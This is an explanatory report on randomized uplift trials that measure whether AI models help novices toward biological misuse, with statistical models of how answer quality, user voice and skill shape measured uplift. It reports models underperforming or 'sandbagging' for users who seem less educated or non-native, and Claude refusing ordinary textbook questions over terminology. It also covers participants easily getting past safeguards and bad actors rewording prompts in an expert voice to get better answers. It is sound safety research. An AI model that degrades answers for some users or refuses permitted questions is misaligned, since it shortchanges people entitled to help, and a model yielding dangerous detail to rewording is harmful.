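# Do worse answers to novices lower AI misuse uplift, or only its measurement?

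## Uplift studies and the question about novices

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance at a task. It is usually a randomized trial, in which researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the model and compare the results. Economists and computer scientists run such trials on programmers, lawyers and students, where better performance is welcome. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), AI safety researchers ask in particular whether the added capability creates or increases a risk, such as by helping someone develop a biological weapon. In this report, uplift means the gain in task success that access to an AI model gives over a stated alternative, usually the internet alone.

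Many misuse studies recruit novices, people with little or no training in the task's field. If the two groups in such a trial finish almost level, the model may add little to the danger, or it may have helped these participants less than it would help a bad actor who wrote differently. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give weaker answers to people who seem inexpert, and novices also ask vaguer questions and catch fewer mistakes. If these handicaps explain the result, a person without them would get more out of the same model than the trial found. This report therefore distinguishes measured uplift, which a study's participants get with the prompts they write, from real-world uplift, which actual bad actors would get using the model in their own way.

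The early studies tested only written work. *The operational risks of AI in large-scale biological attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report from the American research institute RAND, studied groups drawing up attack plans and concluded that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported at most a mild gain among 100 people answering written tasks. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that both conclusions might overstate the results.

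### How a randomized uplift trial works

The definition of a novice differs from study to study. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial with 153 participants in a working biology laboratory. They accepted adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques, but half of the participants came from biological fields. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments for tasks done entirely on a computer. Some had already worked on testing language models or on prompt engineering (wording requests to a model), so a novice in biology can be an experienced user of AI.

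Researchers cannot recruit real terrorists for uplift studies. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners, who described working with stand-ins such as students and professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's.

The next step is random assignment. With enough people, it makes the two groups similar on average in talent, patience and background, so any difference in their results comes from the AI or from luck. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician assign the participants, and they gave everyone a four-hour introduction to language models beforehand so that the training could not cause a difference between the groups.

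One group, the control group, then gets the internet alone, and the other gets the internet plus AI. Keeping AI from the control group is hard because search engines now place AI summaries above their results, and participants can open a chatbot on any phone. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices and network. The measured uplift also depends on what the control group has, since a model may add a lot to a search engine but very little to the help of an experienced colleague.

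All participants attempt the same task, which may be an exam-style question, a written plan, or weeks of practical work. In the laboratory trial, participants had 39 four-hour sessions, with goals but no instructions for reaching them. Any task covers only a small part of what an attacker might try. One of the practitioners told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways nobody studied.

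Scoring should be blind, meaning that scorers do not know which group produced the work. In the laboratory trial, two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups before other staff measured them. Participants always know whether they have a chatbot, since no placebo for one exists, and their expectations may affect how they work.

Last comes the comparison. Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed with the internet alone and 15 of 100 succeed with AI as well. The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it:

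$$\frac{15/100}{10/100} = 1.5$$

The risk difference is the rate with AI minus the rate without it, here 5 percentage points. ("Risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is often an illness.) Each figure omits some information. Success rates of 60% and 40% would also give a ratio of 1.5, but the difference would be 20 points.

When few participants succeed, the result also depends heavily on luck. In the example, the usual 95% confidence interval for the ratio, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from about 0.7 to 3.2. Such a trial could not rule out a modest drop in success or a tripling of it, and its reported result would be "no significant difference". This is a problem for the field because the studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and the smallest had fewer than 20. A null result may therefore be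 too imprecise to reassure, regardless of how participants wrote to the model.

### Why researchers study novices

Few people want to carry out a biological attack, and those who do rarely have the training and resources for it. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes the fear that AI will shrink this gap between motive and skill, and quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, on the danger of lending intelligence to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". If a model can stand in for years of training, more people will be able to attempt an attack, even if no more want to. Zhang and colleagues draw that conclusion from their own results, at least for the knowledge an attack requires.

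A fair objection is that having the skills to carry out a biological attack does not necessarily make a person want to, as Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. This is good evidence that malice is rare among trained biologists, but weaker evidence about everyone else, a far larger group whose intentions have so far mattered less because their attempts would have failed.

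Novices are also only one group to worry about. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the laboratory trial points out that the trial addressed only one threat, a beginner doing bench work with AI help. Whether AI helps a team of experts design something new is a separate question and harder to test.

### What a benchmark measures instead

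In a benchmark, researchers give a model a fixed set of questions directly, with no human participant, and count its correct answers. This yields a model-alone score. These scores are high. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, beat 94% of expert virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting within their own specialties. Until about then, as METR explains, companies could point to models scoring below experts as a reason to think the risk was low. Once models score above experts, companies can no longer make that argument and have to rely mainly on trials with people. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) finds that many benchmark tasks no longer usefully distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated in the hard tasks.

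High benchmark scores don't necessarily carry over to beginners, partly because experts usually write the questions. Hong and colleagues observe that the well-known biology benchmarks use technical terminology, yet people read the scores as predictions of what a novice could do. The experts have already identified the problem, included the relevant details and chosen the right terms. Someone in their first week in a laboratory may not know which details matter, or that their problem has a name.

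In principle, a person could also get more from a model than a benchmark does, by adapting their requests, correcting the model's mistakes and following up. OpenAI gave this as its reason for testing with human participants. Zhang and colleagues mostly saw the reverse. Their novices did far better with AI than without it, but the models alone often did better still. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model can do when used well and what a given user gets from it.

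### Where the help can get lost

A low result may mean that the model gave the study's novices worse answers than it would give other users. The *inferred user* is the model's estimate of a user's knowledge, education and fluency, based on clues such as spelling, vocabulary or a remark about being new to the subject. *Voice* is the wording, vocabulary and self-description that make a user seem more or less expert. *Answer degradation* occurs when a model answers a question with the same content less accurately, completely or willingly because the inferred user seems inexpert. There is direct evidence of this kind of effect. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) reports that every model tested did worse, to some degree, for users with less education or weaker English, and that the drops were largest for users with both. Claude, Anthropic's model,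 also withheld information more often from less educated users.

The problem may instead be the user, who asks poor questions or misjudges the answers. Prompting skill is the ability to give a model the right task, context and follow-up questions, and is separate from knowledge of the field. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that a person who has never used such tools will probably show little uplift but might succeed after six months of learning them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, cites interviewees who often saw participants use the AI less than the researchers had expected.

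Judging answers, however, does take knowledge of the field. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined transcripts from the laboratory trial and found frequent wrong advice and much less reliable answers to low-quality prompts. A beginner could act on a bad recommendation that a specialist might have spotted at once. A prompt that leaves out a necessary fact will tend to get a poor answer whoever sends it, so a low-quality prompt is different from one that only sounds inexpert, though the two are easy to confuse. Answer degradation covers only the loss in quality that remains when the expert and inexpert prompts contain the same facts.

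Sometimes a task also requires things that text cannot provide. Bench work depends on equipment, materials, and skills of hand and eye that people learn by practice. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot study of people who had never worked in a biology laboratory, treats these practical skills as one of the main barriers for novices and separates uplift in them from uplift in knowledge. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and left the acquisition of materials out of their test, so their setting was easier in that respect than an attacker's would be.

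These causes differ in how easily a bad actor could overcome them. If the model gives worse answers only because the user sounds like a novice, rewording the question might be enough to get better ones. A lack of prompting skill can be overcome with practice or with a tool that someone else has built on top of the model. Practical skill takes time in the lab, and better wording can't replace it. A low measured uplift is therefore most reassuring when hands-on difficulty explains it, and least reassuring when the model gave worse answers to people because they sounded like novices.

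A single trial usually cannot separate the model's capability from the participants' ability to use it because, as METR notes, it measures both in one number. Another practitioner complained to Paskov and colleagues that people often conflate how well users do with AI today and how well they would do after a few years of getting better at using it. The second question is often the one that matters for safety.

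### Refusals and classifiers

Safeguards can also weaken answers, but deliberately. AI companies train their models to refuse certain requests. A safeguard classifier is a separate system that checks the user's messages, the model's replies or both for signs of dangerous work, and can block them. METR's post suggests that recent classifiers took teams of engineers months to build. Classifiers also sometimes block legitimate science.

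Researchers often switch the classifiers off for trials, as Hong and colleagues did. OpenAI went further in its 2024 study and gave the expert participants, though not the students, a research version of GPT-4 that answered risky questions without refusing. The reason is that with the safeguards running, researchers could not tell whether a low result meant that the model had little to offer or that the safeguards had worked. Safeguards may also change during a study; one interviewee had noticed the same model refusing more often after an update. However, in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

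Switching off a classifier doesn't change the model behind it, which keeps the refusals it learned in training and any tendency to give less detailed answers to people who sound inexperienced. A trial with every classifier off can therefore still understate what the model would tell someone who sounds like a specialist.

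## Splitting measured uplift into its parts

How much a trial understates what a bad actor could do depends on where the help got lost, and a small formula makes the possibilities easier to compare. Take one task that a person either completes or fails. Without AI, the chance of success is $p_0$. With AI, the person asks the model, receives advice that is either right or wrong, and acts on it. The chance of success is then

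$$p_1 = q\,s + (1-q)\,w$$

where $q$ is the chance that the advice is right, $s$ is the chance of success after right advice, and $w$ is the chance of success after wrong advice. Uplift is $p_1 - p_0$.

Real use is messier, because people ask many questions and an answer can be half right. A refusal also counts here as a failure to give right advice, but it usually leaves a person about where the internet would have left them, at $p_0$. A confident error can waste weeks and leave them worse off. The value of $w$ averages over both refusals and errors.

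*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) uses similar arithmetic to model the joint accuracy of a person and an AI as a function of how often the person follows the AI. Someone who follows every recommendation has $s = 1$ and $w = 0$, and is exactly as accurate as the AI.

Most people follow only some of the advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI was right in 75% of trials. Participants in one condition followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. Using those rates as $s$ and $w$ gives an accuracy of $0.75 \times 0.678 + 0.25 \times 0.438$, or about 62%, so they would have done better by always following the AI. In another condition, participants followed right advice more often (77.4%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4%), which gives about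 67%. They trusted the AI more without getting any better at spotting its mistakes, and this raised their accuracy only because the AI was usually right. If $q$ had been below about 0.47, the same change would have made them less accurate.

### What voice, context and knowledge change

Answer degradation lowers $q$ for people who sound inexperienced (voice), and leaving out a necessary fact lowers it for anyone (context).

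Field knowledge affects both $s$ and $w$, because a trained person can carry out good advice properly and may notice bad advice before acting on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses the term *appropriate reliance* for the ability to tell right AI advice from wrong and act accordingly. Rejecting right advice (under-reliance) lowers $s$, and accepting wrong advice (over-reliance) lowers $w$. In laboratory work, $s$ also depends on manual skill.

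These effects overlap somewhat. People who know a field usually supply better context and sound more expert, so knowledge also raises $q$ indirectly. Voice can also change $s$. If a beginner sounds like a specialist, the model may skip explanations they need, which makes a correct answer less useful to them.

It's also easy to mismeasure how people use advice, because someone who agrees with the AI may already have held the same view. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore counts acceptance only when the person's first decision differed from the AI's. When the data don't include a first decision, it compares people who received advice with a control group that judged the same case without it. Uplift trials have the same problem, because some people who succeed after correct advice would have succeeded without it.

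### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 10% of people complete a task with the internet alone, 40% complete it after correct advice, and 10% complete it after wrong advice, the same as with the internet alone.

| Case | $q$ | $s$ | $w$ | $p_1$ | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice's voice | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 18 points |
| Expert voice | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.325 | 22.5 points |
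| Expert voice, answers harder to use | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 15 points |

Writing like an expert raises $q$ by 0.15 and success by 4.5 percentage points. In general, increasing $q$ by $\Delta q$ raises success by $\Delta q\,(s - w)$, so better answers make no difference to someone who succeeds equally often after right and wrong advice.

Good answers therefore don't guarantee much uplift. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) compared attack plans that non-experts wrote with and without a model. Some model-assisted plans earned ratings equivalent to expert instruction, but the study confirmed a material gain over public tools in only one of four domains, radiological weapons. This could be because non-experts had difficulty using the answers, or because good public sources raised $p_0$.

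In the last row of the table, the person gets more right answers but can do less with each one, and ends up worse off than with a novice's voice. Writing $q'$ and $s'$ for the values in an expert voice, and keeping $w$ the same, the change of voice pays only if

$$s' > w + \frac{q}{q'}(s - w) = 0.10 + \frac{0.60}{0.75} \times 0.30 = 0.34$$

Imitating an expert's voice can therefore make right answers somewhat harder to use, lowering $s$ from 0.40 to 0.34, before the novice would do better in their own voice. Tests on real models are needed to show whether they behave this way and whether imitating an expert's voice raises $q$ at all.

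The formula also shows why the share of the shortfall due to voice may have no single value. Suppose that training in the field would raise $s$ to 0.60 and $w$ to 0.40. A trained person with an expert voice would succeed 55% of the time, 27 points more than the novice. The change of voice adds 4.5 of those points if it comes before training but only 3 if it comes after, and training adds the remaining 22.5 or 24. Voice matters less after training because a trained person is better able to catch the extra mistakes the model makes when someone sounds like a novice.

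### Several steps in a row

A serious misuse attempt would involve many tasks, and small advantages can compound. In the example, the expert voice multiplies success on one task by $0.325/0.28$, or about 1.16. Over three independent steps, each with the same chances, it multiplies success by

$$\left(\frac{0.325}{0.28}\right)^3 \approx 1.56$$

At the same time, the absolute difference shrinks from 4.5 percentage points on a single step to 1.2 points on all three, where the chance of completion rises from about 2.2% to 3.4%. A study that measures one step may therefore understate the relative effect of voice on the whole chain and overstate the absolute effect.

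Independence means that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. This is a strong assumption, because the same person usually attempts every step with the same talents and writing habits. At the opposite extreme, anyone who can complete the first step can complete all of them, and the advantage stays at 1.16 times however long the chain is. A figure between the two seems more realistic, because people differ in ability but also have good and bad luck.

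The calculation also allows only one attempt at each step. Suppose a person can recognise failure and try up to five times, with the same independent chance of success each time. They would then complete a step about 81% of the time if they asked in a novice's voice and 86% if they asked in an expert's. Over three steps, the expert voice's advantage falls from 1.56 times to about 1.21. Repeated attempts can make up for a good deal of bad advice, provided failures are visible and materials don't run out.

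Researchers can avoid multiplying across steps by judging the whole chain directly. Gupta and colleagues had specialists rate individual stages of each plan and, separately, the chance that the entire plan would work. A specialist rating the entire plan can account for how an early mistake would spoil later work, but the rating is still an estimate about a written plan.

### From participants to actual bad actors

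Real-world uplift is an average over the people who would actually misuse the model. Suppose they resemble the participants in every way except that a share $\lambda$ of them adopts an expert voice and gets the better answers. Their average uplift is

$$(1-\lambda) \times 18 + \lambda \times 22.5 = 18 + 4.5\lambda \text{ points}$$

If one in five changes voice, the average is 18.9 points, barely above what the trial measured. If the expert answers are harder to use, as in the table's last row, the average drops to 17.4 points.

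Actors who write as the participants did would also get worse answers outside the study, so a trial that included this degradation measured their uplift correctly. For actors who write differently, the loss is an artefact of who took part. Replacing the trial's 18 points with 22.5 would be right only if every actor wrote like an expert and could use the answers equally well.

A trial can also overstate uplift. Its participants may have experience or training in using AI, as in the trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Hong and colleagues. If they wrote well enough to get $q = 0.75$ while typical actors got 0.60, the trial would report an uplift of 22.5 points when typical actors would gain only 18.

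Two people can meet the same limits on field knowledge and still write to a model very differently. For their biological tasks, for example, Gupta and colleagues required at least one college course in a relevant life science and excluded people who had completed a degree in the field. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers define their population by AI literacy as well as expertise in the field, and state which group, task and form of AI access a result covers.

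Averages can also be misleading because, as Paskov and colleagues point out, policy decisions often depend more on rare or hostile behaviour than on the average effect. An actor who takes the trouble to change voice may also be more persistent or better trained than the rest, with a higher $s$ as well as a higher $q$. Adding 4.5 points for voice would then be too small a correction for that person.

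Medical researchers face a similar problem when they apply a drug trial to patients who were not in it. In Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, the solution is to estimate the effect for each kind of participant and then average again, using the mix of people in the target population:

$$\text{uplift among actors} = \sum_x \pi_x\,u_x$$

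Here $\pi_x$ is the share of actors of kind $x$, and $u_x$ is the uplift among participants of that kind. This way, a trial in which 10% of participants wrote like experts could help estimate uplift in a population in which 50% do.

Reweighting needs data on the target population. Hospitals have records of their patients, but nobody has a representative sample of would-be attackers. The trial must also include every relevant kind of person. If no participant wrote like an expert, reweighting cannot show what participants would have achieved by writing that way.

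A further condition is that participants and people of the same kind outside the study would get the same results on average. Dahabreh and colleagues call this a strong and untestable assumption, and here it looks doubtful. The participants who sound most expert will often be those who know the most about the subject. Their results cannot be used to estimate those of a beginner who has only copied the vocabulary, because the beginner will miss errors that those participants would catch.

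A risk ratio measured in one group is not enough to predict AI's effect in another. In the example, AI raises success from 10% to 28%, a ratio of 2.8. If a trained biologist succeeds 40% of the time without AI, multiplying by 2.8 gives an impossible 112%. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (2022) describes applying a trial's overall ratio to another population as a strong assumption, and develops methods that assume only that the ratio holds among people with the same relevant characteristics.

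### What randomizing AI access can identify

Randomly assigning AI access gives a sound estimate of the average effect of access for these participants on this task. That average includes people who hardly used the chatbot. If half of the AI group in the example never asked the model anything and stayed at 10%, the measured uplift would be 9 points instead of 18. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends first comparing all participants by assigned group, then checking the effect among those who used the AI as intended.

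Random assignment doesn't show how the effect came about. *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) discusses the common criticism that experiments offer only a "black-box view of causality". Two invented worlds illustrate the problem for uplift.

In the first world, the model gives worse answers to people who sound like novices. As before, $q$ is 0.60 in a novice's voice and 0.75 in an expert voice, with $s = 0.40$ and $w = 0.10$. In the second, $q$ is 0.75 for everyone, but the participants are worse at using right answers, so $s$ is only 0.34. Both worlds give $p_1 = 0.28$, so a trial would measure an uplift of 18 points in either. But a bad actor could gain 4.5 points by changing voice in the first world and nothing in the second. A larger trial would measure the 18 points more precisely, but we still couldn't tell which world it was in.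 We couldn't tell from the control group either, since its members never write to the model.

Specialists can estimate $q$ by scoring the advice in the transcripts, which lets them distinguish 0.60 from 0.75. They still can't tell whether a low $q$ came from the participants' voice or from facts missing from their questions. Comparing participants who sound expert with the others won't separate these two causes, because the groups probably also differ in what they know, what they include in their questions and which mistakes they notice.

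Statisticians study this problem as mediation, where a mediator lies on the path between a cause and its effect. In an uplift trial, AI access is the cause, success is the outcome, and the answers a person receives are a mediator. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (Imai, Keele and Yamamoto, 2010) illustrates the difficulty with an experiment that randomly assigned 136 students to watch one of two television news reports on a Ku Klux Klan rally. One report presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a threat to public order. The theory was that the reports changed viewers' tolerance of the Klan by changing how much they cared about free speech or order. The experimenters could assign the reports but not those concerns, and a viewer's political ideology could have influenced both their concern for order and their tolerance. In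 an uplift trial, knowledge of the field could likewise influence both the answers people get and their success in using them.

To separate the paths with such data, researchers must assume that the mediator is as good as random among people with the same assigned condition and recorded background. The 2010 paper stresses that even a randomized experiment cannot test this assumption directly, and proposes calculating how much the conclusion would change if it failed. In the paper's formulas, the total effect equals the mediated effect under one condition plus the direct effect under the other, so the split can depend on order, as it did in the worked example.

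"Access to AI" covers many versions of a treatment, because each participant's messages determine what the model sends back. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the similar example of starting to breastfeed, which can mean a few weeks or several months, with or without other milk, and so can lead to different infant weights. According to *Identification and Estimation under Multiple Versions of Treatment* (2026), ignoring such differences can make results ambiguous and harder to apply elsewhere. A trial of AI access averages over the versions its participants created, and people who write differently would create others.

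To separate voice from skill experimentally, researchers have to vary the voice independently of who the participant is. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes factorial designs, which randomize both the treatment and the mediator, and notes that researchers who can't control the mediator can randomize an encouragement to change it. But Keele, Tingley and colleagues warn in *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search Intervention* that randomizing both is not enough to identify a mechanism. According to *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, a factorial design shows the effect of treatment with the mediator held at a chosen value, but cannot by itself isolate the part of the effect that passes through the mediator. This limit may matter less for safety than for theory. For a bad actor who writes like an expert, the relevant figure is the uplift that people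 of a given skill get when their questions reach the model in an expert voice. Researchers can measure that uplift without dividing the original 18 points among their causes.

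## How answers change with the user a model infers

Changing how a user sounds can affect uplift only if models respond differently as a result. A model that takes someone for a beginner might give a simpler but still correct answer, a less accurate answer, or no answer, and not all of these would lower uplift.

Simplifying an answer doesn't change $q$, the chance that the advice is right, and it can raise $s$, the chance of success after right advice, because the person understands more of it. According to *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), novices need short answers that avoid jargon and explain basic concepts, while experts expect dense ones that start with the conclusion. In *ExPerT* (2026), people at every level of expertise rated answers fitted to their level as more satisfying than standard ones. But a satisfied reader may not notice that something is missing. Simplification becomes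 answer degradation when it makes the answer incomplete, and this lowers uplift if the missing detail matters.

A less accurate answer lowers $q$, and so does a withheld one, though an outright refusal usually does less harm than a confident error. Partial withholding is harder to notice than a refusal, and the user may not realise how much the model left out. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models requests for help with protein design, some involving dual-use targets, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. On the dual-use requests, nine of the 18 frontier models showed a pattern of hedging while still giving some help, which a simple count of refusals misses.

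### Biographies attached to exam questions

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* is the most direct test of whether models answer some people less accurately. In this 2024 study, three MIT researchers put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions and compared the results with and without them. One biography described a neuroscientist with a Harvard doctorate, another a Texan with little schooling who repaired old cars, and another a Russian villager who wrote in broken English. The researchers used 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. All three models are now several generations old.

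On TruthfulQA, Claude, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were all significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers of English. The pattern was weaker on the science questions. Claude did significantly worse for less educated users, Llama 3 had a marginally significant drop for less educated non-native speakers, and GPT-4's small losses could have been due to chance.

Country of origin mattered mainly for less educated users. Among highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between Americans, Iranians and Chinese, although Claude did worse for Iranians. Among less educated users, Claude's accuracy on the science questions fell from 95.6% without a biography to about 92% for Americans, 83–85% for Chinese and 80% for Iranians. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 96% to 93–94% for all three nationalities.

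These biographies differed in more than education, so the researchers also tested pairs of biographies in which only the education level changed, while the hobbies stayed the same and the language was very similar. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Questions | No biography | US, high education | US, low education | Iran, high education | Iran, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
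| Claude Opus | SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Claude Opus | TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-4 | SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| GPT-4 | TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |

GPT-4 showed no significant differences. Llama 3 lost 12 to 23 points on the science questions with every biography, and it did better for the less educated American than for the highly educated one. Perhaps the irrelevant biography distracted a small model. Only Claude did consistently worse for less educated users. On the science questions, it scored 2.4 points lower for the less educated American than for the highly educated one, and the same gap for the Iranian users was 25.5 points.

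In the earlier worked example, which used invented numbers, right advice raised the chance of success by 30 percentage points compared with wrong advice. At that rate, a 2.4-point loss of accuracy would reduce uplift by about 0.7 points, and a 25.5-point loss would reduce it by almost 8. The effect on an uplift trial could therefore be trivial or serious, depending on the model and on who the participants seem to be.

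The accuracy figures count a refusal as a failure to answer correctly, so some of Claude's apparent inaccuracy was withholding. Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Neither trait had much effect alone. Claude refused 3.0% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.8% from highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less than 2% of questions from every group.

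Some of the refusals concerned sensitive subjects, including weapons, drugs and nuclear power. For example, Claude declined to answer a textbook question about nuclear bombs for the Russian villager but answered it correctly when given no biography. It declined other questions because the terminology seemed too technical for someone with the user's background. A novice in an uplift trial could lose help for either reason, but refusals over terminology are less like a safeguard and more like misplaced courtesy.

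### Does preference training explain the results?

The MIT researchers suggest that the cause may be training on human preferences, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Raters who know little about a subject may favour answers that confirm what they already believe. A model could then learn to give agreeable but false answers to people who seem uninformed. The researchers add that training data may carry human prejudice against non-native speakers, whom native speakers often see as less educated and competent.

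Perez, Ringer and colleagues had reported similar behaviour in 2022, in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. They studied "sandbagging", in which a model endorses misconceptions or gives wrong information when the user appears less educated. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* points out that this earlier work described users only as very educated or very uneducated, used only TruthfulQA, tested no publicly available models and reported no baseline. Without a baseline, the results left open whether the uneducated users got worse answers than usual or the educated ones got better answers.

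The 2024 data partly fit the explanation. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did significantly worse for less educated users only on the TruthfulQA questions written to exploit a model's weaknesses, which often involve a popular false belief that the model could agree with. But Claude's largest losses were on ordinary science questions, which usually involve no such belief. Developers also trained all three models on human preferences, yet GPT-4 barely changed in the matched test.

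In several replies, Claude took on the user's character, answering in broken English or remarking that people in "my village" didn't worry about complicated money matters. This may be another cause of its worse answers, since a model playing an uneducated person could get questions wrong whatever its raters preferred. The researchers acknowledge that their generated biographies were caricatures and may have exaggerated the results.

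The study compared only finished models, so its explanation is plausible but unproven. A stronger test would give the same biographies to one model before and after preference training.

### Fluency in writing tasks

Most people don't describe themselves to a chatbot, but the quality of their English can be a clue to who they are. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied this clue in *Lost in Translation*. They collected about 174,000 real prompts in English and Chinese for writing tasks such as drafting emails, editing text and writing fiction. A language model translated the Chinese prompts into English at different levels of fluency, following a marking guide for learners' essays. The guide has four levels each for content, organisation, vocabulary, language use (mainly grammar) and mechanics (such as spelling and punctuation).

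FABLE is a dataset of 190,911 English prompts. The researchers gave the same sample of 5,000 prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 5. The rating model saw a good translation of each request, so its ratings measured how well the answer served what the user had meant.

Spelling and grammar mistakes in the prompts mostly didn't reappear in the answers, but prompts with thinner content, poorer organisation or a narrower vocabulary tended to get answers with the same faults. This second result comes from only three models. Someone who asks for help with an email because their English is weak may therefore get a correctly spelled email that is still badly organised.

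The quality ratings cover all 34 models. A one-point improvement in a prompt's content, vocabulary, language use or mechanics went with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality. The researchers left organisation out of this calculation because it overlapped too much with the other dimensions. For comparison, a tenfold increase in model size went with a rise of about 0.21 points.

Zhou and colleagues describe the difference in quality between the least and most fluent prompts as substantial but don't give a single figure for it. If the four effects add up, going from the lowest to the highest level on all of them would raise the rating by roughly 0.8 to 1.4 points out of 5. This is an extrapolation, and most real users will be somewhere between the extremes.

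Part of this difference isn't due to voice. The instructions for the lowest level of content asked for ideas that were vague, off-topic or insufficient, so some prompts may have lost information that the model needed. Human raters gave 100 of the translations an average of 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning. Mechanics, which is closer to pure voice, had one of the larger effects.

The researchers also compared pairs of prompts with similar meanings, using the same three models as in the mirroring analysis. Better content, vocabulary and mechanics were again associated with better answers. Organisation made almost no difference, and better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers. The grammar result is hard to explain if models simply give better answers to people who sound educated.

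If bad spelling alone led to weaker answers, the reason could be that the model inferred that the user was less capable, or just that the prompt was harder to understand. The difference matters for explaining the effect but less for interpreting a trial, because either way a participant who writes badly gets a weaker answer to the same question.

The ratings are fairly rough, with a correlation of 0.55 between the rating model's scores and those of human raters. The analysis also controlled for answer length, which would hide some of the harm if weaker prompts led to shorter, less complete answers. Fluency is a poor guide to expertise, because a specialist may write weak English and a native speaker may know nothing about the subject.

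### Medical questions in a different style

Researchers can test the effect of style more carefully in medicine, because doctors can judge whether a rewritten case description still calls for the same decision. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compared models with clinicians on 800 clinical cases and found that changes in a patient's gender and style of language altered the models' treatment advice more than the clinicians'.

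In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote patients' descriptions to sound either more emotional and colloquial or more hesitant. In other versions, they swapped or removed the patient's gender. Five models then decided whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician in person, or needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority view of three doctors who had read the original description.

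GPT-4o did best on the original descriptions, with 91.7% correct compared with the doctors' 90.5%. Its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the descriptions were rewritten in emotional, colloquial language. Some rewrites could have accidentally changed the medical facts, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the doctors' majority decision stayed the same. On those cases, GPT-4o lost an average of 3.6 points across the four kinds of rewrite, while the doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8. The other models lost between 1.3 and 14.2 points.

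This is good evidence that harmless differences in presentation can change a model's decisions. It's weaker evidence about novices, because the average includes rewrites that changed the patient's gender, and none of the rewrites varied how much the patient seemed to know. The models also tended to recommend unnecessary care, more so after the rewrites, but extra caution towards someone who sounds anxious is different from giving a beginner worse technical advice.

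In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used 8,011 real conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had reported their backgrounds. They placed each conversation before a fixed question about medicine, law, government benefits, politics or salaries, and had Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answer yes or no, or name a salary. In some of these fields, the answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between men and women, or between Black and White users.

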